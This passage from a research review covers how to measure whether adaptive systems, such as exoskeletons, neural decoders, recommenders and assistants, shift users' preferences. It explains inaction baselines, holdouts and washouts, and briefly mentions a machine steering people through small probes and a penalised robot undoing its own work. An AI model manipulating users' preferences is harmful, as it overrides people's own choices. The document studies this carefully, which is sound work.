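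Participants also rated their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings averaged 0.80 with zero torque and 0.49 with assistance at the timings they had chosen for themselves. The thumbstick did not let them turn the torque down or off, so their choices show which assistance they preferred but not whether they wanted any. They rated agency after a minute of walking in each condition, when the device was still new to them, and practice might narrow the gap.

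All participants began the search from the same four timings. One of these started at 95% of the stride and ended, on average, at 95.3%, and participants tried fewer values for it than for the others. The starting value may have been about right, or participants may have stayed near it because they started there. Some participants explored in only one direction from the start. Schäfer and colleagues doubt that the common starting point mattered much, because the final settings varied widely, but they recommend random starting points for future studies of unguided tuning.

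### An optimiser that lost to its own starting point

Welker and colleagues worked with five people who had lost a leg below the knee. Tuning to reduce metabolic energy use never beat a generic setting by more than 3.5%, barely above the measurement error of 2 to 3%. So they tried tuning for comfort with one of the participants. He walked with each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the one before. After each round of five settings, the algorithm used his answers to choose the next five.

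At the end he ranked the algorithm's starting setting first, a generic setting second, and the algorithm's final setting last. He called the starting setting "just right" and the final one "too passive".

His answers after 23 seconds may have been too noisy to guide the search. A setting that feels good for 23 seconds may also feel wrong after several minutes, or his preference may have shifted along the way. A single ranking by one person isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Including the starting setting in the ranking did show that the search had moved away from something he liked better. Without it, the researchers would have known only that he preferred a generic setting to the tuned one.

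The same man and one other participant had also chosen settings by telling the experimenter what they wanted as they walked. They later tried their choices again without knowing which setting was which. The first man said his was comfortable from the start but "didn't feel good later". The second complained that his had too little push-off and said the setting tuned for metabolic cost had the perfect amount. Both men also used more energy with their own choices than with any other setting in the test.

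### Ratings that rise with exposure

*The impact of gait pattern personalization* (Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten healthy young people in a treadmill exoskeleton that moved their legs for them. Each person tried three walking patterns for two minutes each. One pattern came from a model of how someone with their body would walk, another was an average over many people, and the third was a recording of a randomly chosen stranger's walk.

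Overall comfort and naturalness did not differ significantly between the patterns. But people rated the third trial, whichever pattern it contained, 1.43 points more comfortable and 1.35 points more natural than the first on a seven-point scale. They rated their certainty in their rankings at about 8 out of 10.

Luciani and colleagues could detect this exposure effect because they had varied the order of the patterns and included order in their statistical model. The average pattern scored about 0.75 points higher for comfort than the personalised one (4.09 against 3.34). If they had always put the average pattern first and the personalised one last, the exposure effect of 1.43 points would have made the personalised pattern appear more comfortable by about 0.7 points.

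Nobody tried the same pattern twice, so the study does not show that anyone's preferences drifted. People may have got used to the machine, which would raise every pattern's score without changing how the patterns ranked.

### Inferring a utility function from choices

Wearers cannot try every setting, so engineers use a few noisy answers from each wearer to estimate a latent utility function, a hidden score for each setting that is high for the ones the wearer likes. This utility function plays the same role as the reward function of an AI assistant.

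Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, described each torque profile by six features, such as the height and timing of its peaks, and gave it the reward

*R* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₆*f*₆.

The features *f* are known and the weights *w* differ from person to person. The chance that a wearer chooses profile A over profile B is

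*P*(A) = exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))].

If the rewards are equal, this gives 50%. If A is better by 1, it gives 73%.

The algorithm starts with a range of possible weights and, after each answer, raises the probability of the weights that made the answer likely. A simplified case has one feature, torque, and two equally likely weights, +1 and −1. The wearer compares two profiles one unit of torque apart and picks the stronger one. That answer had a 73% chance under +1 and a 27% chance under −1, so the probability of +1 rises from 50% to 73%. If the wearer picks the stronger profile again, the probability of +1 rises to 88%.

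Now suppose the wearer makes twelve comparisons and picks the gentler profile in the first six, as a beginner, and the stronger one in the last six. The evidence cancels and the credence returns to exactly 50%. Because the weights don't record when each choice was made, a wearer who changed their mind halfway looks the same as one who answered at random.

Ramella and colleagues used twelve comparisons with each of eight healthy people, who walked for 20 seconds with each torque profile. After a rest, participants compared the favourite that the algorithm had learned for them with altered versions of it. Most kept choosing the favourite, but the check failed for four of them when the researchers altered the rise times, which set how quickly the torque builds up. Ramella and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to rise times once the peaks suit them. That is plausible, but those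 four people's preferences might also have changed, or the algorithm might never have learned them. Repeating some of the original twelve comparisons would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that the linear formula can represent "the earlier the better" but not a favourite in the middle of the range.

### Speed, load and fatigue

A wearer may want different assistance when walking faster or carrying more. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, therefore make the utility *f*(*x*, *c*) depend on both the setting *x* and the context *c*. They estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for recovering a smooth function from scattered observations. If setting A has a utility advantage of Δ over setting B in the same context, the chance that the wearer prefers A is

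*P*(A) = Φ((Δ − 0.15) / 0.20),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The 0.15 allows for ties and the 0.20 is the noise in the wearer's judgement. With Δ = 0.35, the wearer picks A 84% of the time, reports a tie 15% of the time and almost never picks B.

The method uses answers from one context to help estimate preferences in another, giving them more weight when the contexts are closer. In simulations, contexts half the tested range apart had a correlation of 0.61, and contexts at opposite ends had a correlation of 0.14. The method is a compromise between fitting each context separately, which wastes data, and pooling all the answers, which treats preferences at a stroll and at a brisk walk as the same.

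Six people tested 101 ankle settings at each of three walking speeds. At faster speeds, they preferred stronger and earlier pushes. Six people, including three from the ankle study, tested an elbow exoskeleton under different loads and after different amounts of tiring exercise. They preferred more torque with heavier loads. When Baek and colleagues reduced the data to five settings per context, sharing information across contexts recovered the full-data estimates better than fitting each context separately, with a correlation of 0.720 against 0.644 for the ankle and 0.526 against 0.476 for the elbow. But sharing did worse than separate fitting in simulations where preferences in neighbouring contexts had little in common, and slightly worse in the elbow study with 20 settings per context.

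Leaving out a context can make stable preferences look like drift. A wearer might always prefer gentle assistance at 1.00 metre per second and strong assistance at 1.50. In the first week, 80% of their comparisons happen at the slow speed. By the eighth week they are fitter, and only 30% do. A log that omits speed would show them choosing strong assistance 20% of the time at first and 70% later, even though their preference at each speed hasn't changed.

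The opposite mistake, attributing real drift to context, can also happen when the context changes steadily over time. In the elbow study, everyone did the conditions without tiring exercise first and those with the most exercise last, to keep fatigue from carrying over between conditions. After exercise, participants preferred more torque and an earlier start, but by then they had also completed 78 trials with the device. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the dose of exercise from the order of testing, so the change the model attributes to fatigue may partly be due to experience.

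### How long does a preferred setting last?

*The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022) provides the best evidence that preferred settings change with experience. Twelve people new to exoskeletons and twelve familiar with them repeatedly tuned the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton by feel, without knowing what they were adjusting. They settled on a preference in 105 seconds on average. The newcomers preferred stronger assistance as the experiment went on. The experienced group preferred stronger assistance than the newcomers did. Experience could also explain this difference, but people who like strong assistance may be more likely to work with exoskeletons.

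Individuals' repeated choices had a typical standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres, while preferences across the whole group ranged from 7.9 to 19.4. The variation within individuals gives a rough threshold for drift. The difference between two single measurements has a standard deviation of 1.7 × √2, or 2.4 newton-metres, so a change must exceed about 4.7 to be distinguished from noise at the usual 95% level. If the wearer tunes the device four times on each occasion and the results are averaged, the threshold falls to about 2.4. These thresholds are probably slightly too high, because any real drift during the experiment would have added to the measured scatter.

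Few studies have followed the same wearers' preferred settings over weeks. Poggensee and Collins followed people over several days, but the 109-minute figure is for how long training kept reducing metabolic cost, not for what people preferred. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) presents Ingraham and colleagues' findings as a guide to how often a device needs retuning, but there is little evidence yet on whether that means every week or every year. Following a wearer's preferences also may not serve them well, because, as Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, nobody knows whether people prefer settings that are good for them in the long term.

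A push of 15 newton-metres may be a different option in the tenth hour than in the first, because the wearer has learned to use it. If the newcomers came to like strong assistance because they had learned to walk with it, their ranking of settings changed, but what they wanted from a walk may have stayed the same.

### Agents that help people form preferences

All these methods assume that people can say what they prefer once they have tried it. Someone shopping for hiking boots may have no view on how deep the tread should be because they have never thought about it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that an AI agent should help such a person form a preference, and that clarifying questions are often not enough. People can usually state a price limit when asked, but they may need to see examples before they know whether they like sequins, and an explanation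 before they can choose between viscose and lyocell.

The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and all of them asked for help at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, judging only by the features they have formed preferences about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but the shopper ended up with it only 27.6% of the time when the preferences had to emerge in conversation. None of the five models tested, all since superseded, exceeded 56% in any product category. The models asked many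 questions and showed examples, but did not explain technical features unprompted.

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, includes a similar case. A simulated shopper wants running shoes with carbon-fibre plates only after the agent mentions a shoe that has them. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of the shopper's preferences less than 30% of the time. The models had the most trouble with preferences like the one for carbon-fibre plates and with those that no available product could satisfy.

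In both benchmarks, the designers decide in advance what the shopper will turn out to want. The CoShop shopper has a target item, taken from a real customer's history, and preferences that all match it. The agent can uncover these preferences but cannot give the shopper different ones. Saracay and colleagues also assume that a preference never changes once formed, though they note that real people's preferences are less stable. A real shopper might want carbon-fibre plates only because the agent mentioned them, and might have wanted something else if the agent had mentioned cushioning instead. Neither benchmark can be used to distinguish an agent that informs people from one that sells to them.

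The 85% figure has a similar limit. The researchers counted a preference as formed if the person typed any answer to the question. They did not test whether the answer would last or whether different examples would have changed it. An evaluator could test the effect of the examples by randomly assigning people different sets. If those who saw mostly expensive sweaters name higher prices, part of the preference came from the examples.

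Asking exoskeleton wearers about their preferences can also change their answers. Baek and colleagues suspect that people who felt a strong push at a bad moment became warier of strong pushes in general. When a participant's comparison contradicted their rating of the same setting, the researchers asked both questions again until the answers agreed, and kept only the final answers. This gives a cleaner utility function, but it discards evidence of how unsettled the preference was and may teach people to be consistent.

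### A procedure for repeated measurement

An evaluator who wants to know whether a wearer's preferences have moved could proceed as follows.

1. Before the wearer starts, choose a few pairs of settings and store them exactly. Include the setting from which tuning will begin. Once tuning has produced a result, add a pair that sets this result against the starting setting.
2. At each session, stop the device from adapting, since a device that keeps learning changes what the wearer is judging. Use the same speed, load and rest period as before, and record them. Let the wearer warm up until the device no longer feels strange.
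3. Present every pair at least twice in random order, swapping which setting comes first. Use the same wording each time and do not reveal which setting is which. Let the wearer try some pairs for several minutes, because comfort can fade.
4. Keep all the answers, including the contradictory ones.
5. Measure skill separately, with a fixed task and a fixed setting that stay the same across sessions.

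A single changed answer is weak evidence of drift. In Ramella and colleagues' formula, a wearer for whom one setting is better by 1 picks it 73% of the time. The wearer's answers to two identical comparisons will therefore disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), even if nothing about the wearer has changed. The evaluator should compare how often answers disagree between sessions with how often they disagree within one. If the rates are about the same, there is no evidence of drift. If answers a month apart disagree much more often, and mostly in one direction, the wearer's ranking of the settings has probably changed.

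The skill record helps to interpret a change in how the wearer ranks the settings. While skill is still improving, a new ranking may only reflect what the wearer can now do with each setting. Measurements should therefore continue after skill levels off, when practice is less likely to explain any further change. Testing whether the device caused that change requires a comparison group or a period without the device.

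## Telling change caused by the AI from other change

A log from a running system records what the AI did and how the user responded. To find out whether the AI changed the user, an evaluator has to compare this record with what would have happened without the AI, which no log contains. The record itself is also ambiguous. If someone clicks on more cooking videos in June than in January, they may like cooking more, or the feed may have offered more cooking videos because of what they clicked in January.

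### One estimate, two possible users

Laboratory measurements have the same problem. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, analyses the experiment in which Madduri and colleagues estimated how people changed their muscle activity while a decoder adapted to them. Two equations describe the setting:

*y*ₜ = *D*ₜ*u*ₜ and *u*ₜ = *U*ₜ(*x*ₜ, ξₜ).

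The first is Madduri's decoder equation, with *y* now standing for the cursor's velocity. In the second, *U* is the user's own rule for turning what they see of the target and cursor (*x*) into muscle activity (*u*), and ξ covers noise and anything hidden. Nobody can observe *U*, so for each window between decoder updates the team estimated an encoder, the table of weights *E* that minimises

Σ‖*u*ₛ − *E**x*ₛ‖²

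over all the moments *s* in the window. If this estimate changes from one window to the next, it is tempting to conclude that the user adapted.

Waggoner proves that two different users can produce the same series of estimates. One follows a fixed rule, *u*ₛ = *E*₀*x*ₛ. The other follows *u*ₛ = (*E*₀ + Δₛ)*x*ₛ, where the deviation Δ changes from moment to moment but cancels out within every window:

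Σ Δₛ*x*ₛ*x*ₛᵀ = 0.

The best-fitting weights depend only on the window's totals of *u*ₛ*x*ₛᵀ and *x*ₛ*x*ₛᵀ, so the deviations cancel out and the estimate is *E*₀ for both users. Suppose there is one muscle signal, *E*₀ is 2, and the cursor is one unit off target at each of four moments. The fixed user responds with 2, 2, 2, 2 and the changing user with 3, 3, 1, 1. The estimate is 2 for both, although the changing user's response has fallen by two-thirds.

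This example is rather contrived, since the changing user has to return to 3 at the start of the next window. Steady improvement over several minutes would still show up in the estimates. Shorter windows would reveal the user who alternates, but would make the estimates noisier.

The opposite mistake, seeing change in a user who has not changed, is probably more common. Waggoner points out that a new decoder alters the situations the user faces, which can change the estimate even if the user's rule stays the same. This can happen when the user's response is not proportional to the error. Suppose a user always responds with the square root of the error. While errors are around 4, the response is 2 and the estimated weight is 0.5. When the decoder improves and errors shrink to about 1, the response is 1 and the estimated weight doubles to 1. Recommender logs can mislead in the same way. Someone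 who always watches the first two cooking videos of the day and skips the rest will click on a smaller share of cooking videos when the feed offers more, which can look like a loss of interest.

Madduri and colleagues varied the decoder's settings in random order, so their evidence that the settings affected the user and decoder as a pair still stands. Waggoner objects to attributing the result to the user alone, and he proposes three remedies.

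- **Random probes.** The experimenter adds small random changes to the decoder. Chance alone determines them, so they produce a variety of errors that neither the user nor the decoder's learning has selected. In the square-root example, probes that produced errors of both 1 and 4 in the same window would reveal the curve. They would not expose the user whose deviations cancel.
- **Constraints on the user model.** The researcher assumes a hidden state, such as skill, and limits how it can change. A rule that skill cannot drop by two-thirds and recover every 20 seconds excludes the alternating user. The conclusion is then only as good as the rule.
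- **Longer runs without resets.** Temporary adjustments have time to fade and lasting ones to build up, which is hard to see when the decoder starts afresh every five minutes.

All three help to establish how a user changed. Finding out whether they would have changed anyway requires a baseline.

### Defining the induced shift

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to what would have happened in the AI's absence. They write θₜ for the user's cognitive state at time *t*, meaning everything that affects how the user evaluates outcomes, including beliefs and emotions. They then assume an inaction policy, π₀, under which the AI always does nothing. The inaction baseline is the probability distribution over the sequences of states that the user might go through under π₀. An AI with policy π influences the user if

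P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π₀),

where *H* is the number of steps.

This gives a yes or no, but an evaluator usually wants an amount. That requires a measure *m*, such as the probability that the user picks one stored option over another. The induced shift at time *t* is then

*I*ₜ = E[*m*(θₜ) | π] − E[*m*(θₜ) | π₀],

the average under the AI minus the average under inaction.

The two definitions can disagree. If an AI makes half its users keener on political videos and the other half less keen by the same amount, it has influenced them, but the average shift is zero. Under the strict definition, an AI will nearly always count as influencing its users, because almost anything it does will alter someone's state slightly. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a similar problem for AI systems that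 designers penalise for changing their surroundings. Where small disturbances have large effects, every action looks like a departure from the baseline.

Neither definition requires the AI to have aimed at the change. An AI that acted at random would still influence its users if their preferences ended up different from what they would otherwise have been.

### What counts as doing nothing

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes three baselines for measuring an AI's side effects: the state of the world when the AI started, the state if the AI had never acted (the inaction baseline), and the state if it had skipped only its latest action. Comparing a user's preferences with the starting state attributes every change to the AI, including those that come with age. Skipping only the latest action misses whatever built up over the previous months. The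 inaction baseline avoids both problems, but penalising an AI for departing from it can lead the AI to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back, because the vase would have fallen if the robot had done nothing. An assistant that had helped someone to enjoy running might likewise have a reason to put them off it again.

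Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. For a prosthesis, it could mean no device, a device that stays switched off, or one whose decoder never updates. A switched-off prosthesis can still affect its wearer through its weight and appearance. A frozen decoder can also affect the wearer. According to *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, engineers developed co-adaptive algorithms partly because decoders become unstable in long use. A wearer with a frozen decoder may come to avoid delicate grips as control deteriorates. If that wearer were the baseline, the adaptive device would appear to have created a taste for delicate grips.

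Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. An exoskeleton that stopped helping mid-step could cause a fall.

Researchers usually compare an algorithmic feed with a list of posts in reverse chronological order, though they have also used other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. A chronological feed has biases of its own. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models it as showing each followed account in proportion to how much it posts, so an account that posts nine times a day gets nine times the exposure of one that posts once. The model also counts a user as following any account they engaged with in the previous period. The platform's algorithm may have contributed to that engagement, in which case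 the baseline already includes some of the AI's influence. On X, the algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026), so comparing it with the chronological feed mixes the effect of the ranking with the effect of a larger pool of posts.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) would ideally compare users with people who could see all the available content and choose freely. Since nobody can do that, the paper uses random recommendations for the comparison, which at least remove the system's control over what people see. But a real person might give up on a random feed within minutes.

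An assistant's effect on its users is better measured against whatever they would use instead, which might be a search engine or another company's assistant, than against an empty reply. *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests an empty reply as a way for AI agents in general to do nothing, but a user who has asked a question will take it to mean the assistant is broken. Suppose a new assistant increases users' liking for bullet points by 10 percentage points compared with having no assistant, and rival assistants increase it by 8. A regulator who wants to know what assistants do to people would put the induced shift at 10 points, while a company that wants to know what its own product adds would put it at 2.

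### Five ways to get a comparison

| Design | What it can identify | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | The total induced shift, relative to what the holdout group uses | Some people go without the AI, and its effects can leak to them |
| Staggered introduction | The effect of longer exposure | It needs many users, and eventually nobody is left without the AI |
| Random probes | How users respond now to a small change in the AI | The AI briefly works less well, and slow changes may not show |
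| Washout | How much of a shift reverses without the AI | Users lose the AI, and losing it may change them too |
| Simulated counterfactual users | A forecast for systems that nobody has used yet | The forecast depends on the model of the user |

A randomised holdout withholds the AI from a randomly chosen group of users. News, seasons and ageing affect both groups alike, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the AI. This works only if the AI does not affect the holdout group indirectly. Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, describes how two recommenders in the same experiment often train on each other's data, and confirms with data from a large test on a global recommender that this biases the results. If a new recommender makes its users fonder of short videos, their clicks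 can lead the old recommender to offer more short videos to the holdout group, and the measured shift will probably be too small. Training each recommender only on its own group's data reduces the bias but leaves each with less data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that isolating the groups completely is often infeasible. A holdout also misses effects of the AI that reach everyone, such as creators making more of what the new recommender rewards.

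Staggered introduction gives the AI to different groups at different times. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which one randomly chosen group gets a new feature immediately and others join one period at a time. In any given week, the evaluator compares people who have had the feature for months with people who have just received it. Both groups have the same feature in the same week, so a difference between them must come from the longer exposure's effect on users.

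This is close to what an evaluator of preference drift wants, but Sadeghi and colleagues studied features that were the same for everyone. A personalised AI will have had months to adapt to the early group. The evaluator would have to give both groups the same unpersonalised version during the measurement, or the difference between the groups will partly reflect changes in the AI.

Splitting users into many groups is also expensive. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend using two groups instead and calculating

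(*T*ₜ − *T*₁) − (*C*ₜ − *C*₁),

where *T* and *C* are the averages for the users with and without the feature, in period *t* and in the first period of the test. This leaves out the feature's immediate effect and keeps only what develops with exposure. (If the starting measurements come from before the feature arrives, the same formula gives the total effect.) With *n* users, a variance of σ² in each period and a correlation of ρ between periods, the result has a variance of 8(1 − ρ)σ²/*n*, compared with 2*k*σ²/*n* for a staggered design with *k* groups. For a test of 12 weeks with 13 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the staggered design needs 6.5 times as many users for the same precision. The two-group method's weakness is that it cannot separate learning by users from a feature that simply works better at some times of year.

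An example from Sadeghi and colleagues shows why an evaluator should wait before interpreting a change. In a test on its news homepage, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button with one that opened the Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The increase then shrank day by day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people had been clicking because they expected the button to open Outlook.com, and Microsoft stopped the test early.

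Companies sometimes introduce an AI tool to some workers before others for their own reasons, which lets researchers compare the two groups without arranging an experiment. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Outages of the assistant, which served as short, accidental washouts, provided evidence that workers had learned from it. This is evidence of a change in skill, however, and workers who become better at answering customers may have the same preferences as before.

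An evaluator could run random probes in a feed by filling a few places with randomly chosen posts. These probes show how a user responds today. To measure how months of use have changed the user, the evaluator would have to repeat them at intervals and compare the results with those from a holdout group. Probes can also be misused. The machine in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment relied on small variations of this kind to steer people, so an evaluator should keep probe results out of the AI's training data.

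Simulated users are the only option for a recommender that nobody has tried yet. In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on what users had seen and chosen. The network estimates a user's current preferences and predicts their next choice, then adds that choice to the user's history and predicts the one after. Repeating this with a different recommender forecasts how preferences would develop under it.

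They tested the method on artificial users whose true preferences they knew. After training on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, the network closely predicted how preferences would move under random recommendations. The users' preferences drifted one way under random recommendations and the opposite way under a recommender trained for long-term engagement, so measuring change from their starting preferences would have understated the shift the recommender induced.

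With real users, researchers can check the predicted choices but not the estimated preferences. The method also needs data from many different recommenders and an assumption about how preferences produce choices. The result can depend on that assumption. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), simulated users who chose items according to their preferences consumed less extreme content with a recommender than without one, contrary to what some audits had suggested.

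### When people need the device

Withholding a new video feed for three months does a person little harm, but someone left without a prosthetic hand might lose their job, so an evaluator cannot ethically withhold the device just to create a holdout group. A washout, in which people stop using a device they already have, can be worse, because they may have lost the skills they relied on before or given away their old device.

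There are partial substitutes. The evaluator can give everyone a working prosthesis and randomise only whether its decoder adapts. This identifies the shift caused by adaptation but not the shift caused by having the device. If a clinic cannot supply everyone at once, it can stagger the introduction by drawing lots among people with equally urgent needs, without making anyone wait longer than the shortage requires. For a washout, the wearer can return to a familiar fixed setting for a few supervised days, with the right to stop at any time. A few days may be too short for a habit to fade. If so, it is better to leave the question open than to take the device away for longer.

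If researchers run a trial because they suspect the AI changes what people want, giving participants the AI also carries a risk. Participants should know about this suspicion before they agree to take part, although telling them may affect their answers.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial, a company recruits 1,000 people and randomly gives half of them an assistant that suggests replies to their messages and learns from the ones they accept. The other half, the holdout group, use the same messaging program without the assistant. Everyone answers the same kind of test message at the start, after 12 weeks, and after a further 4 weeks in which nobody has the assistant. They can send a ready-made reply, which is the same for everyone, or write their own.

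| Share choosing the ready-made reply | Start | After 12 weeks | After washout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant group | 30% | 54% | 42% |
| Holdout group | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| Difference | 0 points | 18 points | 6 points |

The share rose by 24 points in the assistant group and by 6 points in the holdout group. The induced shift is (54 − 30) − (36 − 30) = 18 points. After the washout, the difference between the groups is 6 points, so 12 of the 18 points reversed and 6 persisted. Without the holdout group, the company would have seen the share fall from 54% to 42% and concluded that the remaining 12-point increase over the original 30% was a lasting effect of the assistant.

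With 500 people in each group and one choice per person, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for both differences. The 18-point shift is clearly more than chance, but the lasting difference, measured at 6 points, could be anywhere from 0 to 12. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 3 points. The remaining difference might also have faded after another month.

The averages also don't show how individuals changed. An 18-point shift could mean that 18 in every 100 people switched to ready-made replies because of the assistant, or that 28 switched to them and 10 switched away. The 6-point rise in the holdout group might have nothing to do with AI, or it might have happened because these people received more AI-written messages from friends in the other group and got used to the style. In that case, 18 points underestimates the assistant's effect.

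Most importantly, the figures do not show what kind of change took place. People in the assistant group may have developed a skill, becoming quicker at judging whether a ready-made reply will do. They may have formed a habit of pressing the button without thinking. Or they may have come to prefer how the ready-made replies sound. The washout does not settle this, because skills can last for years and a real preference can fade in weeks.

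To separate these explanations, the company could ask everyone to write their own reply first, then show it next to the ready-made one, in random order, and ask which they would rather send. Choosing the ready-made reply would then save no effort, and there would be no familiar button to press. To measure skill separately, the company could also time people as they judge ready-made replies and check how often they miss a mistake. If the 18-point difference disappears in this test, the assistant mainly changed what was easy or habitual. If most of it remains, and the two groups are equally good at judging replies, the assistant probably changed which reply people prefer.

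## How far recommenders and chat assistants change their users

Much of the experimental evidence on induced shifts comes from recommenders, the systems that choose which songs, videos or posts a person sees. Some of these experiments measure how people rate a song, others how long they stay on an app or what they think about a war, and an effect on one may be weak evidence of an effect on the others. Some research on chat assistants measures changes in the assistant but not in the user.

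### Ratings that follow the displayed prediction

Many recommenders show a predicted rating next to an item and later ask users for their own. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether the prediction affects the user's rating. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy, and most of them saw a made-up prediction of the rating they would give it, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five. Among people who saw the prediction before watching, the average rating was 2.78 after the low prediction and 3.48 after the high one, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average.

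Other participants saw the prediction only after the episode, and it made about as much difference (2.88 against 3.43). It cannot have changed how much they enjoyed watching, so it must have changed how they remembered their enjoyment or how they converted it into a star rating. This fits Slovic's view that people often construct a preference while answering.

In the second experiment, a working recommender picked a show for each of 197 people. Each person saw its real prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.52 stars higher after the raised prediction than after the lowered one, while showing the real prediction made no difference compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star of distortion in the prediction moved their ratings by an average of 0.35 stars. The effect varied widely between people,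 with the correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings ranging from −0.27 to 0.87.

*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* describes three experiments with digital songs in which randomly assigned recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay, even after the researchers allowed for their tastes. The Carlson business school's page *Shawn Curley* reports that people were willing to pay 10 to 15% more for each extra star.

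In a more recent experiment with simpler cues, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) played 30 people ten-second excerpts of songs they had already rated. Before each excerpt, a recommender predicted that the listener would like or dislike it. On a nine-point scale, "dislike" cues lowered the ratings of songs people liked by 0.78 points, and "like" cues raised the ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. Every excerpt came with a cue, so these figures are differences between the two cues, not between a cue and no cue.

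It is less clear how much trust matters. Cheung and colleagues used three recommenders, which were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, and participants trusted the most accurate one more from the first ten songs onwards. Yet in the main analysis, accuracy had no detectable effect on how far the cues moved ratings. A second analysis compared ratings of the same song under different recommenders. "Dislike" cues lowered a song's rating by 0.26 points more when they came from the most accurate recommender than from the least accurate one, but there was no such difference for "like" cues. In the television experiment, some people read that the system was at an early stage and its prediction was tentative. Among them, the gap in ratings between high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. But based on the published averages and spreads, this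 shrinkage is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2020) found that star ratings, download counts and recommendations had no influence when people bought songs with real money after exploring them at leisure. This appears to conflict with the willingness-to-pay experiments. One possible reason is that people had time to listen to the songs.

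The other null result is about how long the effect lasts. In *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), participants saw an artist recommended with an explanation, such as the artist's popularity with their friends, and rated how likely they were to listen. A few days later they listened to the music and rated it. The type of explanation no longer made a significant difference, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.17. The study attributes this to the delay, but participants had also heard the music by then, and that alone might have overridden the explanation.

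### When the rating becomes training data

A recommender that learns from ratings will treat a distorted rating as information about the user. The joke experiment provides rough numbers for what happens next. Its average result amounts to

rating = taste + 0.35 × (prediction − taste).

If the system's prediction is 1.5 stars too high, the user's rating is 0.53 stars too high. Suppose the system adopts that rating as its new estimate of the user's taste and shows it with the next joke of the same kind. The error falls to 0.18 stars in that round and 0.06 in the one after. The loop corrects itself because the user absorbs only about a third of each error.

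The system's accuracy is harder to judge. Its prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars, but the user's rating was only 0.97 stars from that prediction, so an engineer who compares predictions with ratings will underestimate the error by about a third.

A distortion also persists if the company adds it again each time. If a shop always displays one star more than it has estimated, to clear unsold stock, the first rating comes back 0.35 stars too high and the second 0.47. The error levels off at 0.35/0.65, or 0.54 stars. This assumes that people keep absorbing about a third of the distortion however often they meet it, which Adomavicius and colleagues left for later research.

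*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) recommends preventing the bias when ratings are collected rather than removing it afterwards. It calls later removal very problematic because the effect of the displayed number varies so much across users and items. In its laboratory experiments, some interface designs prevented the bias better than others.

### A campaign to send people to bed

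Video platforms learn mostly from what people watch. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied how a campaign affected this learning on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave the reminders a small ranking bonus in each of these users' feeds until one appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 others.

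The treatment group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and its total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference became too small to detect.

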